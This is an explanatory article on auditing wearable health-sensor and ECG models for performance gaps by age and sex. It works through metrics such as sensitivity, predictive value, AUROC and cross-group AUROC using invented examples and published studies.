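# Testing health-sensor models for differences in performance by age and sex

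## What does an audit by age and sex measure?

Smartwatches, rings, patches and phones carry sensors that record signals from the body. Many of these devices also run models, which are programs that their makers have fitted to recordings from earlier volunteers. The models turn the signals into judgements about health, such as a warning of possible high blood pressure or a score for a night's sleep. Makers and researchers often summarise how well a model works in a single figure for everybody. A subgroup audit measures performance separately in defined groups, such as women and men, or people under and over 60, and compares the results.

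Researchers call an audit by age and sex a disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the term for any assessment that reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed parties and responsibilities, and it typically covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. A subgroup audit includes only the measurement of performance.

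### From signal to alert

Take a watch that warns of possible hypertension, the medical name for high blood pressure. Its optical sensor shines light into the skin and picks up changes in the volume of blood there, a technique that goes by the name of photoplethysmography (PPG). The result is a wave that rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software cuts the wave into windows, short stretches of perhaps a minute, and discards those in which the wearer was moving, since movement distorts the signal. A model then gives each remaining window a score for how likely it is to come from someone with hypertension. The software averages each person's scores over several weeks and compares the average with a threshold. Anyone above the threshold gets an alert. (Apple (2025) describes roughly this chain for its own hypertension feature.)

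The audit checks whether the alert was right by comparing it with a second, trusted measurement, the reference standard. For hypertension, this could be an arm cuff that the same person uses at home, morning and evening, over the same weeks. If the average cuff reading is above the clinical limit, the person counts as having hypertension. The audit makes one comparison per person because each wearer contributes many windows of sensor data, which are not independent.

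*The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPG also yields pulse rate, blood oxygen and breathing rate, and makers derive stress and sleep scores from such measurements. An accelerometer records movement, from which models infer steps, type of activity, walking pattern and sleep. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical impulses and is used to detect irregular rhythms such as atrial fibrillation (AF). Skin-conductance sensors measure how easily a small current passes through the skin, which changes with sweating, and models treat these changes as a sign of emotional arousal.

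None of these signals visibly shows a wearer's age or sex. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) point out in *(Un)fair devices* that a photograph shows a person's skin tone fairly plainly, while an oximetry trace does not. Most of what an auditor wants to know about a wearer is similarly hard to see in the signal, so someone has to have asked for it and recorded it.

### One table, six metrics

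Suppose 1,000 adults wear the watch and use the cuff. The numbers below are invented, and this watch detects far more hypertension than Apple's does.

| | Hypertension (cuff) | No hypertension (cuff) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 182 true positives | 80 false positives | 262 |
| No alert | 18 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 738 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table, and the common metrics for a yes-or-no alert all come from its four inner cells.

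| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition who get an alert | 182 / 200 | 91.0% |
| Specificity | Share of people without it who get no alert | 720 / 800 | 90.0% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerted people who have it | 182 / 262 | 69.5% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unalerted people who do not have it | 720 / 738 | 97.6% |
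| Accuracy | Share of all people whom the watch classifies correctly | 902 / 1,000 | 90.2% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 2×182 / (2×182 + 80 + 18) | 0.79 |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right among people who have a condition and among people who don't. But a wearer knows only whether the device gave an alert, and wants to know whether they have the condition. The two predictive values measure how often an alert, or the absence of one, is correct, which is why Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider them more clinically relevant in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

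The last two rows can be misleading. A watch that never alerted anyone would have 80% accuracy in this group, and 98% in a group where only 2% had hypertension. F1 ignores true negatives, so it would stay at 0.79 even if ten thousand people without hypertension were added and none of them got an alert. It also depends on which outcome the analyst labels "positive". If that were the absence of hypertension, the same table would give an F1 of 0.94. Of the 32 measures Van Calster and colleagues examined, only F1 failed both of their criteria, which were roughly that a model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either be purely statistical or weigh the consequences of errors properly.

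All six figures were calculated at one threshold. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank people no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change it.

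Such a change would ruin the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 20% probability, about 20% have the condition. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian-cancer model on 894 women and found an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied. Equal AUROCs among women and among men therefore do not guarantee equal sensitivity. If all the women's scores are a little lower, the model may rank people just as well within each sex while the common threshold detects a smaller share of the women who have the condition.

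Some models output a number, such as a pulse rate, and need a different metric. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference from the reference, ignoring its direction. If a watch is off by +2, −3 and 0 beats per minute in three people, the mean absolute error is 5/3, or about 1.7. Because this metric ignores direction, a watch that always reads five beats low in older people has the same mean absolute error as one that reads five beats high or low at random in them. Averaging the signed errors distinguishes the two watches.

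### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

Prevalence, *p*, is the share of a group that has the condition. Out of everyone in the group, a share *p* × sensitivity are true positives and a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) are false positives. So

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity and specificity fixed, PPV still rises as *p* rises.

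Hypertension shows this clearly across age groups. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that combined the error rates of Apple's feature, about 41% sensitivity and 92% specificity, with US survey data on adults who were unaware of having hypertension. Of those aged 60 and over, 45% had it. The formula gives 0.41 × 0.45 = 0.185 for true positives and 0.08 × 0.55 = 0.044 for false positives, so the PPV is 81%. In adults under 30, 14% had hypertension, and the analysis put the PPV at 47%. The absence of an alert is less reliable in the older group, where 34% of people without one would still have hypertension, compared with 10% in the younger group.

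The calculation applies the same sensitivity and specificity at every age, so none of that difference comes from the model performing better or worse on older people's pulses. A subgroup audit would have to test whether sensitivity and specificity really are the same at every age.

### The same table, split by sex

The standard procedure for a disaggregated evaluation is to split the evaluation data by group and compute the same metric for each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) sets this out formally. If *S*ₐ is the data from group *a* and *m* is the metric, the estimate for that group is *m*(*S*ₐ). The 1,000 invented wearers again serve as an example.

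| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| With hypertension | 80 | 120 |
| – alerted | 68 | 114 |
| – missed | 12 | 6 |
| Without hypertension | 420 | 380 |
| – falsely alerted | 42 | 38 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 62% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 91% |

The gap between sensitivities of 95% and 85% is 10 percentage points as a difference, and 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89 as a ratio. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 would mean no gap. Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), in *Writing about health inequality*, warn against confusing percentage points with per cent, which is easy to do here. The drop from 95% to 85% is 10 percentage points, or about 10.5 per cent.

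The watch misses 15% of women with hypertension and 5% of men. The difference is still 10 points, but the ratio is 3. "Sensitivity in women is 89% of that in men" and "the watch misses women three times as often" describe the same 18 missed people, but most readers would form rather different opinions of the watch from the two sentences. In general, the ratio makes the gap look larger for whichever outcome is rarer. With a weak alert that catches 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of sensitivities is 0.75 and the ratio of miss rates is only 1.17, so the gap looks larger when expressed as a ratio of sensitivities.

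There is still a decent case for reporting misses. Barocas and colleagues argue that harm is directly related to the error rate, so that doubling the miss rate doubles the number of people harmed. They also cite the US standards institute NIST, which found that readers tend to become indifferent to differences among numbers in the high nineties. A ratio alone can also mislead, because a threefold gap could mean 15% against 5% or 0.3% against 0.1%. Bergen and colleagues advise giving both an absolute and a relative measure. Printing each group's value next to these measures removes most of the remaining ambiguity.

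The 13-point gap in positive predictive value needs more careful interpretation because hypertension is also less common among these women (16%) than among the men (24%). If the model's sensitivity for women matched the 95% it achieves for men, their predictive value would rise only to 64%. Most of the gap would remain even if sensitivity and specificity were identical for both sexes. The gap still matters to a woman deciding how seriously to take an alert, but it is weak evidence that the model handles women's signals badly.

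*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data represent the population accurately but reflect real-world disparities.

### Whom each error harms

A missed condition harms the person who has it, and not only because they get no alert. The University of Utah researchers caution that the lack of an alert could reassure some people and discourage them from getting a proper cuff measurement. That reassurance is least justified in older adults, according to the researchers' own figures.

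False alarms affect people without the condition and the clinics that see them. As an example of the possible scale, *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* describes 3,820 older adults with hypertension in Japan who used a home ECG monitor for three months. Of these, 1,700 received at least one notice of possible AF. Physicians who read the recordings confirmed AF in 220 people, about 13% of the number alerted. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* mentions a 2020 case in which AF notifications led one person to make repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and doctors.

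These harms are rarely equally bad. One way to combine them is net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend. It is the share of people who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the second share multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a detection. If nine false alarms are as bad as one detection is good, the invented watch has a net benefit of 0.182 − 0.080/9 = 0.173, compared with 0.111 for alerting everyone. Net benefit cannot exceed prevalence, so the raw values for women (0.127) and men (0.220) are not directly comparable. Dividing each by its group's prevalence gives 0.79 for women and 0.91 for men.

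An audit can miss people who get no result. If the software discards too many of someone's windows, that person never reaches the threshold comparison and usually never enters the confusion table. Apple's validation study excluded 366 of its 2,229 participants from the main analysis because of insufficient watch or reference data or major protocol violations. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in face recognition, where testing identification only on images in which software has already detected a face misses every detection failure.

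Leaving out people who received no result can change a gap substantially. Suppose another 20 women and 6 men with hypertension had worn the invented watch and received no result. If they count as undetected, the watch detects hypertension in 68 of 100 women (68%) and 114 of 126 men (90%), and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 22. An audit that left them out would miss more than half of the 22-point gap.

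### What the records hold about age and sex

Age is simple to define, but not every dataset includes it. Schipper and colleagues found age data in 178 of 186 studies that validated PPG measurements from consumer wearables. Yfantidou and colleagues reviewed computing papers from a leading journal on wearable and mobile technology and found that fewer than four in ten reported age.

Sex is reported more often there than age and is harder to interpret. Bergen and colleagues use "sex" for biological and physiological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, and "gender" for the norms and roles that a society attaches to being a woman or a man. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which may differ from the sex on their birth certificate. The distinction between sex and gender could matter to an audit because a performance gap caused by heart size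 would presumably follow sex, while one caused by how people wear a device might follow gender.

Most datasets cannot separate sex from gender. They have one field with two options, often with no record of how it was filled in. Of the 186 studies that Schipper and colleagues reviewed, 179 reported participants' sex, but most did not explain how they had assessed it, and none reported any intersex participants. Only 112 of the 147 clinical studies in *Scoping review of wearable device data evaluated in clinical studies* reported sex. Medical software has the same problem. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 online calculators with a field for sex or gender. All of them offered two options, and in 16 the label did not match the options, mostly because the field was labelled "gender" and the options were "male" and "female".

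Health records are a poor substitute. Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues (2025), in *When algorithms infer gender*, cite a study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which every record contained legal sex but only 20% had information on gender identity or sex assigned at birth. Asking people directly is a better and inexpensive method. Fenway Health, a community health centre in Boston, asks patients at registration for their sex assigned at birth and then, separately, for their current gender identity.

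## Can a good overall score hide a failure in one group?

Overall sensitivity is an average of the groups' sensitivities, and each group counts in proportion to its share of the people with the condition. Suppose 10% of the people with hypertension in a study are older and a watch detects 50% of them, while it detects 90% of the rest. Overall sensitivity is

$$0.10 \times 50\% + 0.90 \times 90\% = 86\%$$

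Few readers who saw the overall figure of 86% would guess that the watch misses half of the older people with hypertension. If it missed all of them, the overall figure would still be 81%. A group lowers the average by its share of cases times the gap between its detection rate and everyone else's, which here is 10% of 40 points, or 4 points.

Overall metrics weight groups differently: sensitivity by the number of people with the condition, specificity by the number without it, positive predictive value by the number of alerts, and accuracy by the total number of people. A group can therefore make up half of a study but have little influence on one of these metrics. If a study includes 1,000 younger people, 20 of whom have the condition, and 1,000 older people, 200 of whom have it, the younger people are 50% of participants but only 9% of cases. Overall sensitivity could then hide a failure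 in the younger group.

The weights also come from the study's volunteers, who may differ from the eventual users. If older people made up half of the users with hypertension, the watch in the first example would detect 70% of cases, compared with the 86% reported in the study.

### How sorting people by age raises the AUROC

The AUROC compares pairs of people, one with the condition and one without. Some pairs come from the same group and others span two groups, and the overall figure mixes them. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the decomposition:

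$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} P(g \mid \text{case}) \times P(h \mid \text{non-case}) \times P(\text{case from } g \text{ outranks non-case from } h)$$

The first factor is the share of cases who belong to group *g*, and the second is the share of non-cases who belong to group *h*. We can apply this to the 2,000 people above, using a useless "sensor" model whose only input is the age band. The model gives everyone in the older band the same high score and everyone in the younger band the same low score. By convention, a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

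| Case | Non-case | Pairs | Share of pairs | Case outranks non-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Younger | 19,600 | 5.0% | 0.5 |
| Older | Older | 160,000 | 40.9% | 0.5 |
| Older | Younger | 196,000 | 50.1% | 1 |
| Younger | Older | 16,000 | 4.1% | 0 |

The weighted sum gives an overall AUROC of 0.73, but within each age band the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. The overall score is higher because half of all pairs compare an older case with a younger non-case, and the model ranks all of those correctly.

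The overall score of 0.73 is correct, and a clinic choosing whom to test from a group of mixed ages would do better with this model than by choosing at random. But wearers already know their age and want a sensor to add information beyond it. The scores within each age band measure that added information much better.

Performance within the younger band also has little effect on the overall AUROC. Pairs of two younger people make up 5% of all pairs in the table, so if a real model's AUROC in that band fell from 0.9 to 0.5, those pairs would lower the overall AUROC by only 0.02.

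Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, encountered this problem with recordings of a sustained vowel from 68 Swedish participants, some of whom had COPD, a lung disease that blocks airflow. When people rather than recordings were counted, eight of the 37 participants without COPD had no counterpart with COPD within five years of their age, although the dataset's original publication described the two groups as matched to within that range. In the full group, models that used only demographics, only the voice, or both performed about equally well, so it was unclear whether the voice added anything.

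Kafentzis and Arvaniti then repeatedly drew pairs of people of similar age, one with COPD and one without. In these pairs, age alone had an AUROC of 0.510. The best voice model without age scored 0.717, with a wide 95% interval of 0.552 to 0.859, and models that included age scored between 0.531 and 0.679. The voice probably carried some information about COPD, although the recording conditions could also explain the result. Removing age from a model's inputs would not have ruled out an effect of age, because the voice itself changes with age.

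### Apple's behaviour model

The largest wearable example comes from Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, in *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025). They trained a model on 15 million weeks of data from 161,855 American iPhone and Apple Watch owners. The participants' average age was 41, and 36% were women. The inputs are hourly values of 27 quantities that the devices calculate from their sensors, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. The model condenses each week into an embedding, a list of numbers, and is trained to make embeddings from the same person similar. Erturk and colleagues then used linear models to predict 57 health outcomes from the embeddings, fitting them on 80% of participants and testing them on the other 20%.

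The study compared the behaviour model with an earlier PPG model, a combination of the two, and a baseline. The baseline consists of the mean and standard deviation of all 27 quantities, plus age, sex and body mass index, so it is not purely demographic, although it is sometimes taken to be. The behaviour model beat the baseline on 39 of 47 questions about medical history and medication, by a median of 0.017 in AUROC, and the combined model was the best of the four on 42.

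All of the embeddings can encode age and sex even when neither is an explicit input. A linear model predicted age from the combined embeddings with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, and sex with an AUROC of 0.999.

The table gives AUROCs for the outcomes that Erturk and colleagues split by age and sex. The oldest band begins at about 50, except for pregnancy, where it begins above 33.

| Outcome and model | Overall | Men | Women | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
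|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, PPG | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.855 | 0.889 |
| Heart failure, behaviour | 0.858 | 0.830 | 0.802 | 0.618 | 0.763 | 0.815 |
| Calcium-channel blockers, behaviour | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.796 | 0.682 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| Smoking, behaviour | 0.843 | 0.802 | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.793 |
| Respiratory infection, behaviour | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.749 |
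| Respiratory infection, combined | 0.763 | 0.776 | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| Pregnancy, combined | 0.921 | – | – | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.925 |

The baseline's score drops the most. For predicting who takes calcium-channel blockers (drugs for blood pressure or heart rhythm), it scores 0.793 overall but 0.460, 0.492 and 0.485 in the three age bands, slightly worse than guessing. Erturk and colleagues consider this expected because the baseline uses age as an input, and comparing people of similar age removes much of that information. That would make the baseline a real example of the age-only model above.

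The decomposition casts doubt on this. Given those figures within the bands and the number of users in each, a model that ranked every older person above every younger one would score about 0.69 overall, well short of 0.793. The results by ethnicity are more decisive. Among White participants, who were of all ages, the baseline scores 0.523. They made up 85% of the people tested and 81% of those taking the drug, so about 69% of all pairs consist of two White participants. If the baseline ranked every other pair correctly, its overall AUROC would be

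$$0.69 \times 0.523 + 0.31 \times 1 = 0.67$$

No single set of scores can produce both 0.523 and 0.793. The baseline's heart-failure results fail the same check (0.824 overall, against a ceiling of 0.74), and the combined model's results for calcium-channel blockers narrowly fail it (0.858 against 0.847). The overall and subgroup figures presumably come from different fitted models, so comparisons among the table's subgroup columns are safer than comparisons with the "overall" column. A good overall score can hide a failure in one group, as the arithmetic of the age-only model shows, but the fall from 0.793 to below 0.5 is poor evidence of the size of this effect.

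The PPG model's AUROC for heart failure is 0.865 overall, but 0.751 in people aged 33 or younger and 0.889 in the oldest band. The youngest band's low score has little effect on the overall figure because pairs from within that band make up less than 4% of the total. The band's estimate is imprecise because only about 29 people in it had heart failure, against 58 in the middle band and 169 in the oldest. Even so, its whole interval (0.650 to 0.840) lies below the oldest band's (0.862 to 0.914). An audit by sex alone would have missed this difference, since the AUROC is 0.885 in men and 0.881 in women.

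An overall score can also favour a different model from the one that works best within groups. For heart failure, the combined model scores 0.889 overall and PPG alone scores 0.865, but PPG alone scores slightly higher in all three age bands, by at most 0.014.

### The infection gap and its intervals

For respiratory infections, such as colds, flu and COVID-19, the behaviour model has an AUROC of 0.759 in men and 0.725 in women. The baseline is worse for both sexes but has almost no gap between them (0.627 and 0.630). Adding PPG to the behaviour model raises the overall AUROC from 0.749 to 0.763, but the gain is 0.017 in men and only 0.002 in women.

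The published 95% intervals are narrow, 0.753 to 0.766 for men and 0.716 to 0.733 for women. Erturk and colleagues computed them with a bootstrap. They drew many random samples from the test data with replacement, recalculated the AUROC for each sample and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They don't state whether they drew people or weeks. The infection results count weeks, and every week from one week before a reported infection to four weeks after it counts as positive. Weeks from the same person, like windows, aren't independent, so drawing them one at a time would make the intervals too narrow. Kafentzis and Arvaniti avoided this by drawing whole participants.

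A rough calculation suggests that the gap between men and women would remain if the intervals accounted for repeated weeks from the same person. The test data include about 7,000 positive weeks, probably from some 1,700 people, or about four weeks each. If a person's four weeks carried no more information than one, the correct intervals would be about twice as wide (the square root of four). The men's interval would then start at 0.747 and the women's would end at 0.741, so they still wouldn't overlap. The gap looks real for these participants, who reported their own infections. But AUROC doesn't show whether women would get fewer correct alerts, because it isn't tied to a particular alert threshold.

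### Equal AUROC, unequal sensitivity

Two groups with equal AUROCs can have very different sensitivities at a shared threshold. Suppose a model gives these scores to ten men and ten women, with each woman scoring 20 points below a corresponding man.

| | Five with the condition | Five without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 90, 80, 70, 60, 40 | 48, 45, 35, 30, 22 |
| Women | 70, 60, 50, 40, 20 | 28, 25, 15, 10, 2 |

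Within each sex, there are 25 ways to pair a person who has the condition with one who doesn't. The person with the condition scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92 for both sexes. With an alert threshold of 55, the device detects four of the five men with the condition (80% sensitivity) but only two of the five women (40%), with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 33 detects all five men and four of the women, but it also causes false alarms for three healthy men, though for no healthy women. Separate thresholds of 55 for men and 35 for women would give both sexes 80% sensitivity with no false alarms, but no shared threshold can do this.

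Kallus and Zhou propose a measure that detects this, the cross-group AUROC (xAUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case from another. In the example, a man with the condition scores higher than a woman without it in all 25 pairs (1.00), while a woman with the condition scores higher than a man without it in only 18 (0.72). The two within-group and two cross-group figures have equal weight here, so the pooled AUROC is their average, 0.89, which doesn't reveal the problem. Even when the groups' average scores are equal, the cross-group figures can differ if one group's scores are more spread out among cases or among non-cases.

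Kallus and Zhou tried the measure on data from 4,658 people in the Framingham heart study, predicting who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. Their logistic regression had the same AUROC, 0.768, in men and women. But it ranked a man who developed the disease above a woman who did not with probability 0.795, and a woman who developed it above a man who did not with probability 0.737. In a separate test, they rescaled one sex's scores without changing the order of people within that sex. The two cross-group probabilities became almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.758, while the overall AUROC changed only from 0.771 to 0.772.

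Such a gap does not prove that a model is faulty. If a disease is rarer in women, a model with correct probabilities will give women lower scores on average, and the cross-group figures will usually differ for that reason alone. Kallus and Zhou point out that the measure draws cases and non-cases at random without regard to how common each is in a group, so calling a difference unfair depends on a judgement about which people should face similar risks of misranking. Rescaling women's scores upwards to close the gap would also spoil their calibration if it was good. The gap is still useful to an auditor because it shows, before anyone has chosen a threshold, that a shared one will probably treat the groups differently.

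*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that classifies medical images. Two subgroups, neither based on age or sex, have AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.82, but sensitivity is 37% in one and 15% in the other. Accuracy is higher in the subgroup where the model misses more cases (91%, compared with 89%), because most images in both subgroups are negative and the model rarely raises a false alarm.

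### When the overall score is a fair summary

Overall figures are often adequate. If every group has the same sensitivity, the overall sensitivity equals that value whatever the mix of users. The invented watch in the previous section has a specificity of 90% in both women and men, so its overall specificity of 90% is accurate for each sex. Its overall sensitivity of 91% isn't accurate for either, because sensitivity is 85% in women and 95% in men.

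*OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of wearable data, compares models on three kinds of task, including predicting health outcomes for 1,762 participants. It also recalculates the results for men, women, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. The models' ranking and skill scores in each group are similar to those for everybody. The benchmark reports the lowest of the four groups' skill scores beside the overall one, which takes only one extra column and makes a failure in one group much harder to overlook. However, the older group has no upper age limit, so its average could still hide poor performance in people over 75.

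An auditor has to calculate the group figures at least once to find out whether an overall score is fair. For sensitivity or specificity, each group's value should be close to the overall value at the threshold the device uses, with intervals narrow enough to exclude a difference that would matter. For the AUROC, the cross-group figures should also be close to the within-group ones. An overall AUROC above that of every group is a warning sign, because comparisons between groups must be raising it. The behaviour model's infection results pass this last check by age (0.749 overall, and 0.738 to 0.752 in the age bands) but still have the gap by sex.

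An overall score can thus be a fair summary for one attribute and a bad one for another. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model on survey data from nearly 1.3 million people and found an AUROC of 0.717 overall, 0.723 in men and 0.712 in women. The overall figure is close to the figure for each sex, but the study also reports a gap of 13.5 points for elderly people. The model did little better than chance for them, although their risk of diabetes was the highest.

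Checking age and sex separately may not be enough either. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on a tool for auditing clinical models, cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on chest X-ray classifiers. In that work, missed diagnoses were most common in intersectional subgroups (those defined by two or more attributes), even where the overall AUROC was above 0.90.

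## What gaps appear in heart and pulse sensing?

Heart models, too, can have gaps that appear only when an audit combines attributes. Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, audited a neural network that uses an ECG to estimate the five-year risk of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. The data came from 290,252 patients who had an ECG at Stanford's hospital between 2008 and 2018, of whom 50,956 developed heart failure within five years. The recordings were 12-lead ECGs, the hospital standard, which show the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, while a watch records it from one. Kaur and colleagues tested the model on 160,312 recordings, using only the first from each patient.

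| Group | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.78 | 0.78–0.79 |
| Men | 0.77 | 0.77–0.77 |
| Aged 0–40 | 0.80 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Aged over 80 | 0.66 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Black patients, all ages | 0.78 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Black patients aged 0–40 | 0.69 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Black women aged 0–40 | 0.69 | 0.62–0.77 |
| White patients aged 0–40 | 0.80 | 0.78–0.81 |

Scores differ by 0.14 between the youngest and oldest age bands, but by only 0.01 between women and men. An audit by race alone would have shown almost no gap, since the four largest racial groups scored between 0.77 and 0.79. In the youngest band, however, Black patients scored 0.69, while the other three groups scored 0.80 to 0.82.

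Kaur and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to women, because racial differences among young men were not significant. The evidence for that is fairly weak, since the interval for young Black women is 0.15 wide and their results did not differ significantly from those of young Black men. Young Black women had the lowest AUROC in their age group, but people over 80 had an even lower one.

The model also underestimated the risk of heart failure for Black patients, especially Black women. Using the same alert threshold for all patients would therefore tend to miss more of their cases.

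### Attempts to close the gap

Black patients made up only 4% of the Stanford data, so Kaur and colleagues tried training on equal numbers from each of the four largest racial groups. The gap among young patients remained. They also trained and tested a separate model on each racial group and each age band, but this reduced neither the racial gap nor the age gap. Both methods leave less data for training, and they acknowledge that this makes the results hard to interpret.

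They also tried giving the model each patient's race, age and sex. One version added these details to the ECG as extra channels. In another, the network first condensed the ECG into a short list of numbers, and the details were added to that list. Performance did not improve significantly in any subgroup of race and age. The racial gap among young patients shrank, partly because the model became worse for the other groups.

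Changing the alert threshold helped more. A probability threshold of 0.20 gave the best F1 for all patients together, but the best threshold for individual groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.30. For young Black women, a threshold of 0.15 raised F1 by 11 points, sensitivity by 21 and positive predictive value by 3 compared with the shared threshold. For Black men over 80, a threshold of 0.10 raised F1 by 10 points and sensitivity by 27, but lowered positive predictive value by 1.

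New thresholds leave the ranking of patients unchanged, so they can't raise the AUROC of 0.69. The gains in F1 may also be somewhat optimistic. On the same data, a threshold that maximises a group's F1 can never score below a shared one, and Kaur and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose the thresholds. (In the journal version, Kaur and colleagues count 326,518 patient encounters and 59,817 cases, but the conclusions are the same.)

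### Age in other ECG models

Several newer models also perform worse in older people. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released model, on one ECG from each of 45,878 patients. The model detects structural heart disease, meaning faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers. The study used ultrasound scans as the reference standard. The AUROC was 0.773 (95% interval 0.766 to 0.779) in patients under 65, 0.751 (0.743 to 0.758) in those aged 65 to 79, and 0.732 (0.722 to 0.742) in those 80 or older.

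The overall AUROC was 0.790, higher than in any of the three age bands, because it includes comparisons between patients in different bands. Age helps the model rank these patients, since it is one of the model's inputs and the share of patients with the disease rises from 32% in the youngest band to 70% in the oldest.

*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* reports that a model for detecting weak pumping by the heart's main chamber performed significantly worse in people aged 65 and over (0.884) than in those under 65 (0.940). *Fine-tuning an ECG Foundation Model to Predict Coronary CT Angiography Outcomes* (2025) reports that a model for detecting narrowed coronary arteries performed broadly similarly across subgroups, but somewhat better in younger people.

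Performance doesn't always decline with age. In *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection*, sensitivity and specificity both rose with age for a model that detects a narrowed aortic valve. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) tested a model for rare heart conditions and found similar results at all ages from 10 to 90, with AUROCs and specificities above 90%. Specificity fell to 78% in children under 10 and 85% in people over 90.

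Single-lead ECGs are closer to what a watch records, but the evidence on age is less clear. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision*, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), used one lead from hospital recordings. They write that performance declined steadily with age in most categories, but their table doesn't show a steady decline for any of the five outcomes it covers. For structural heart disease overall, the AUROCs from the youngest age band to the oldest are 0.683, 0.691, 0.641 and 0.677. For weak pumping, the AUROC rises from 0.912 under 50 to 0.961 at 65 to 74, then drops to 0.855 from 75, with an interval of 0.685 to 0.978. The age bands contain 2,172 recordings and the split by sex contains 3,181, so about a third are missing from the age comparison.

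### Sex in other ECG models

Differences by sex are mostly small and don't consistently favour women or men. EchoNext-Mini did slightly better in women (0.801, against 0.778 in men), as the Stanford model did. The model for rare conditions did better in men, by 0.8% in AUROC, 1.2% in sensitivity and 1.7% in specificity. The AUROCs reported by He and colleagues were 0.697 in women and 0.708 in men, with overlapping intervals.

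*Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (Patel, An and Chen, 2026) compared three models that predict heart failure, using data from 187,694 patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack. In all three models, the sexes differed by less than 0.009 on the C-index, which extends the AUROC to predictions of how soon something happens. The models performed relatively well for Black patients, but the study did not split the results by age. The Stanford model also had no racial gap when all ages were combined, so this study can't show whether the Stanford finding in young Black patients holds elsewhere.

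A model that detects acute heart failure performed equally well in women and men, with an AUROC of 0.997 for both, according to *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure*. Scores this close to 1 leave almost no room for a gap, so the result is weak evidence about sex gaps in harder tasks.

Two studies report weaker results in women. The aortic-valve model had lower specificity in women than in men in every age group, which would mean more false alarms. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* reports results by age and sex together. Women over 75 had the lowest F1, at 0.868, compared with 0.911 for men under 40. F1 depends on how common the abnormalities are in each group, so the difference may not be due to the model alone.

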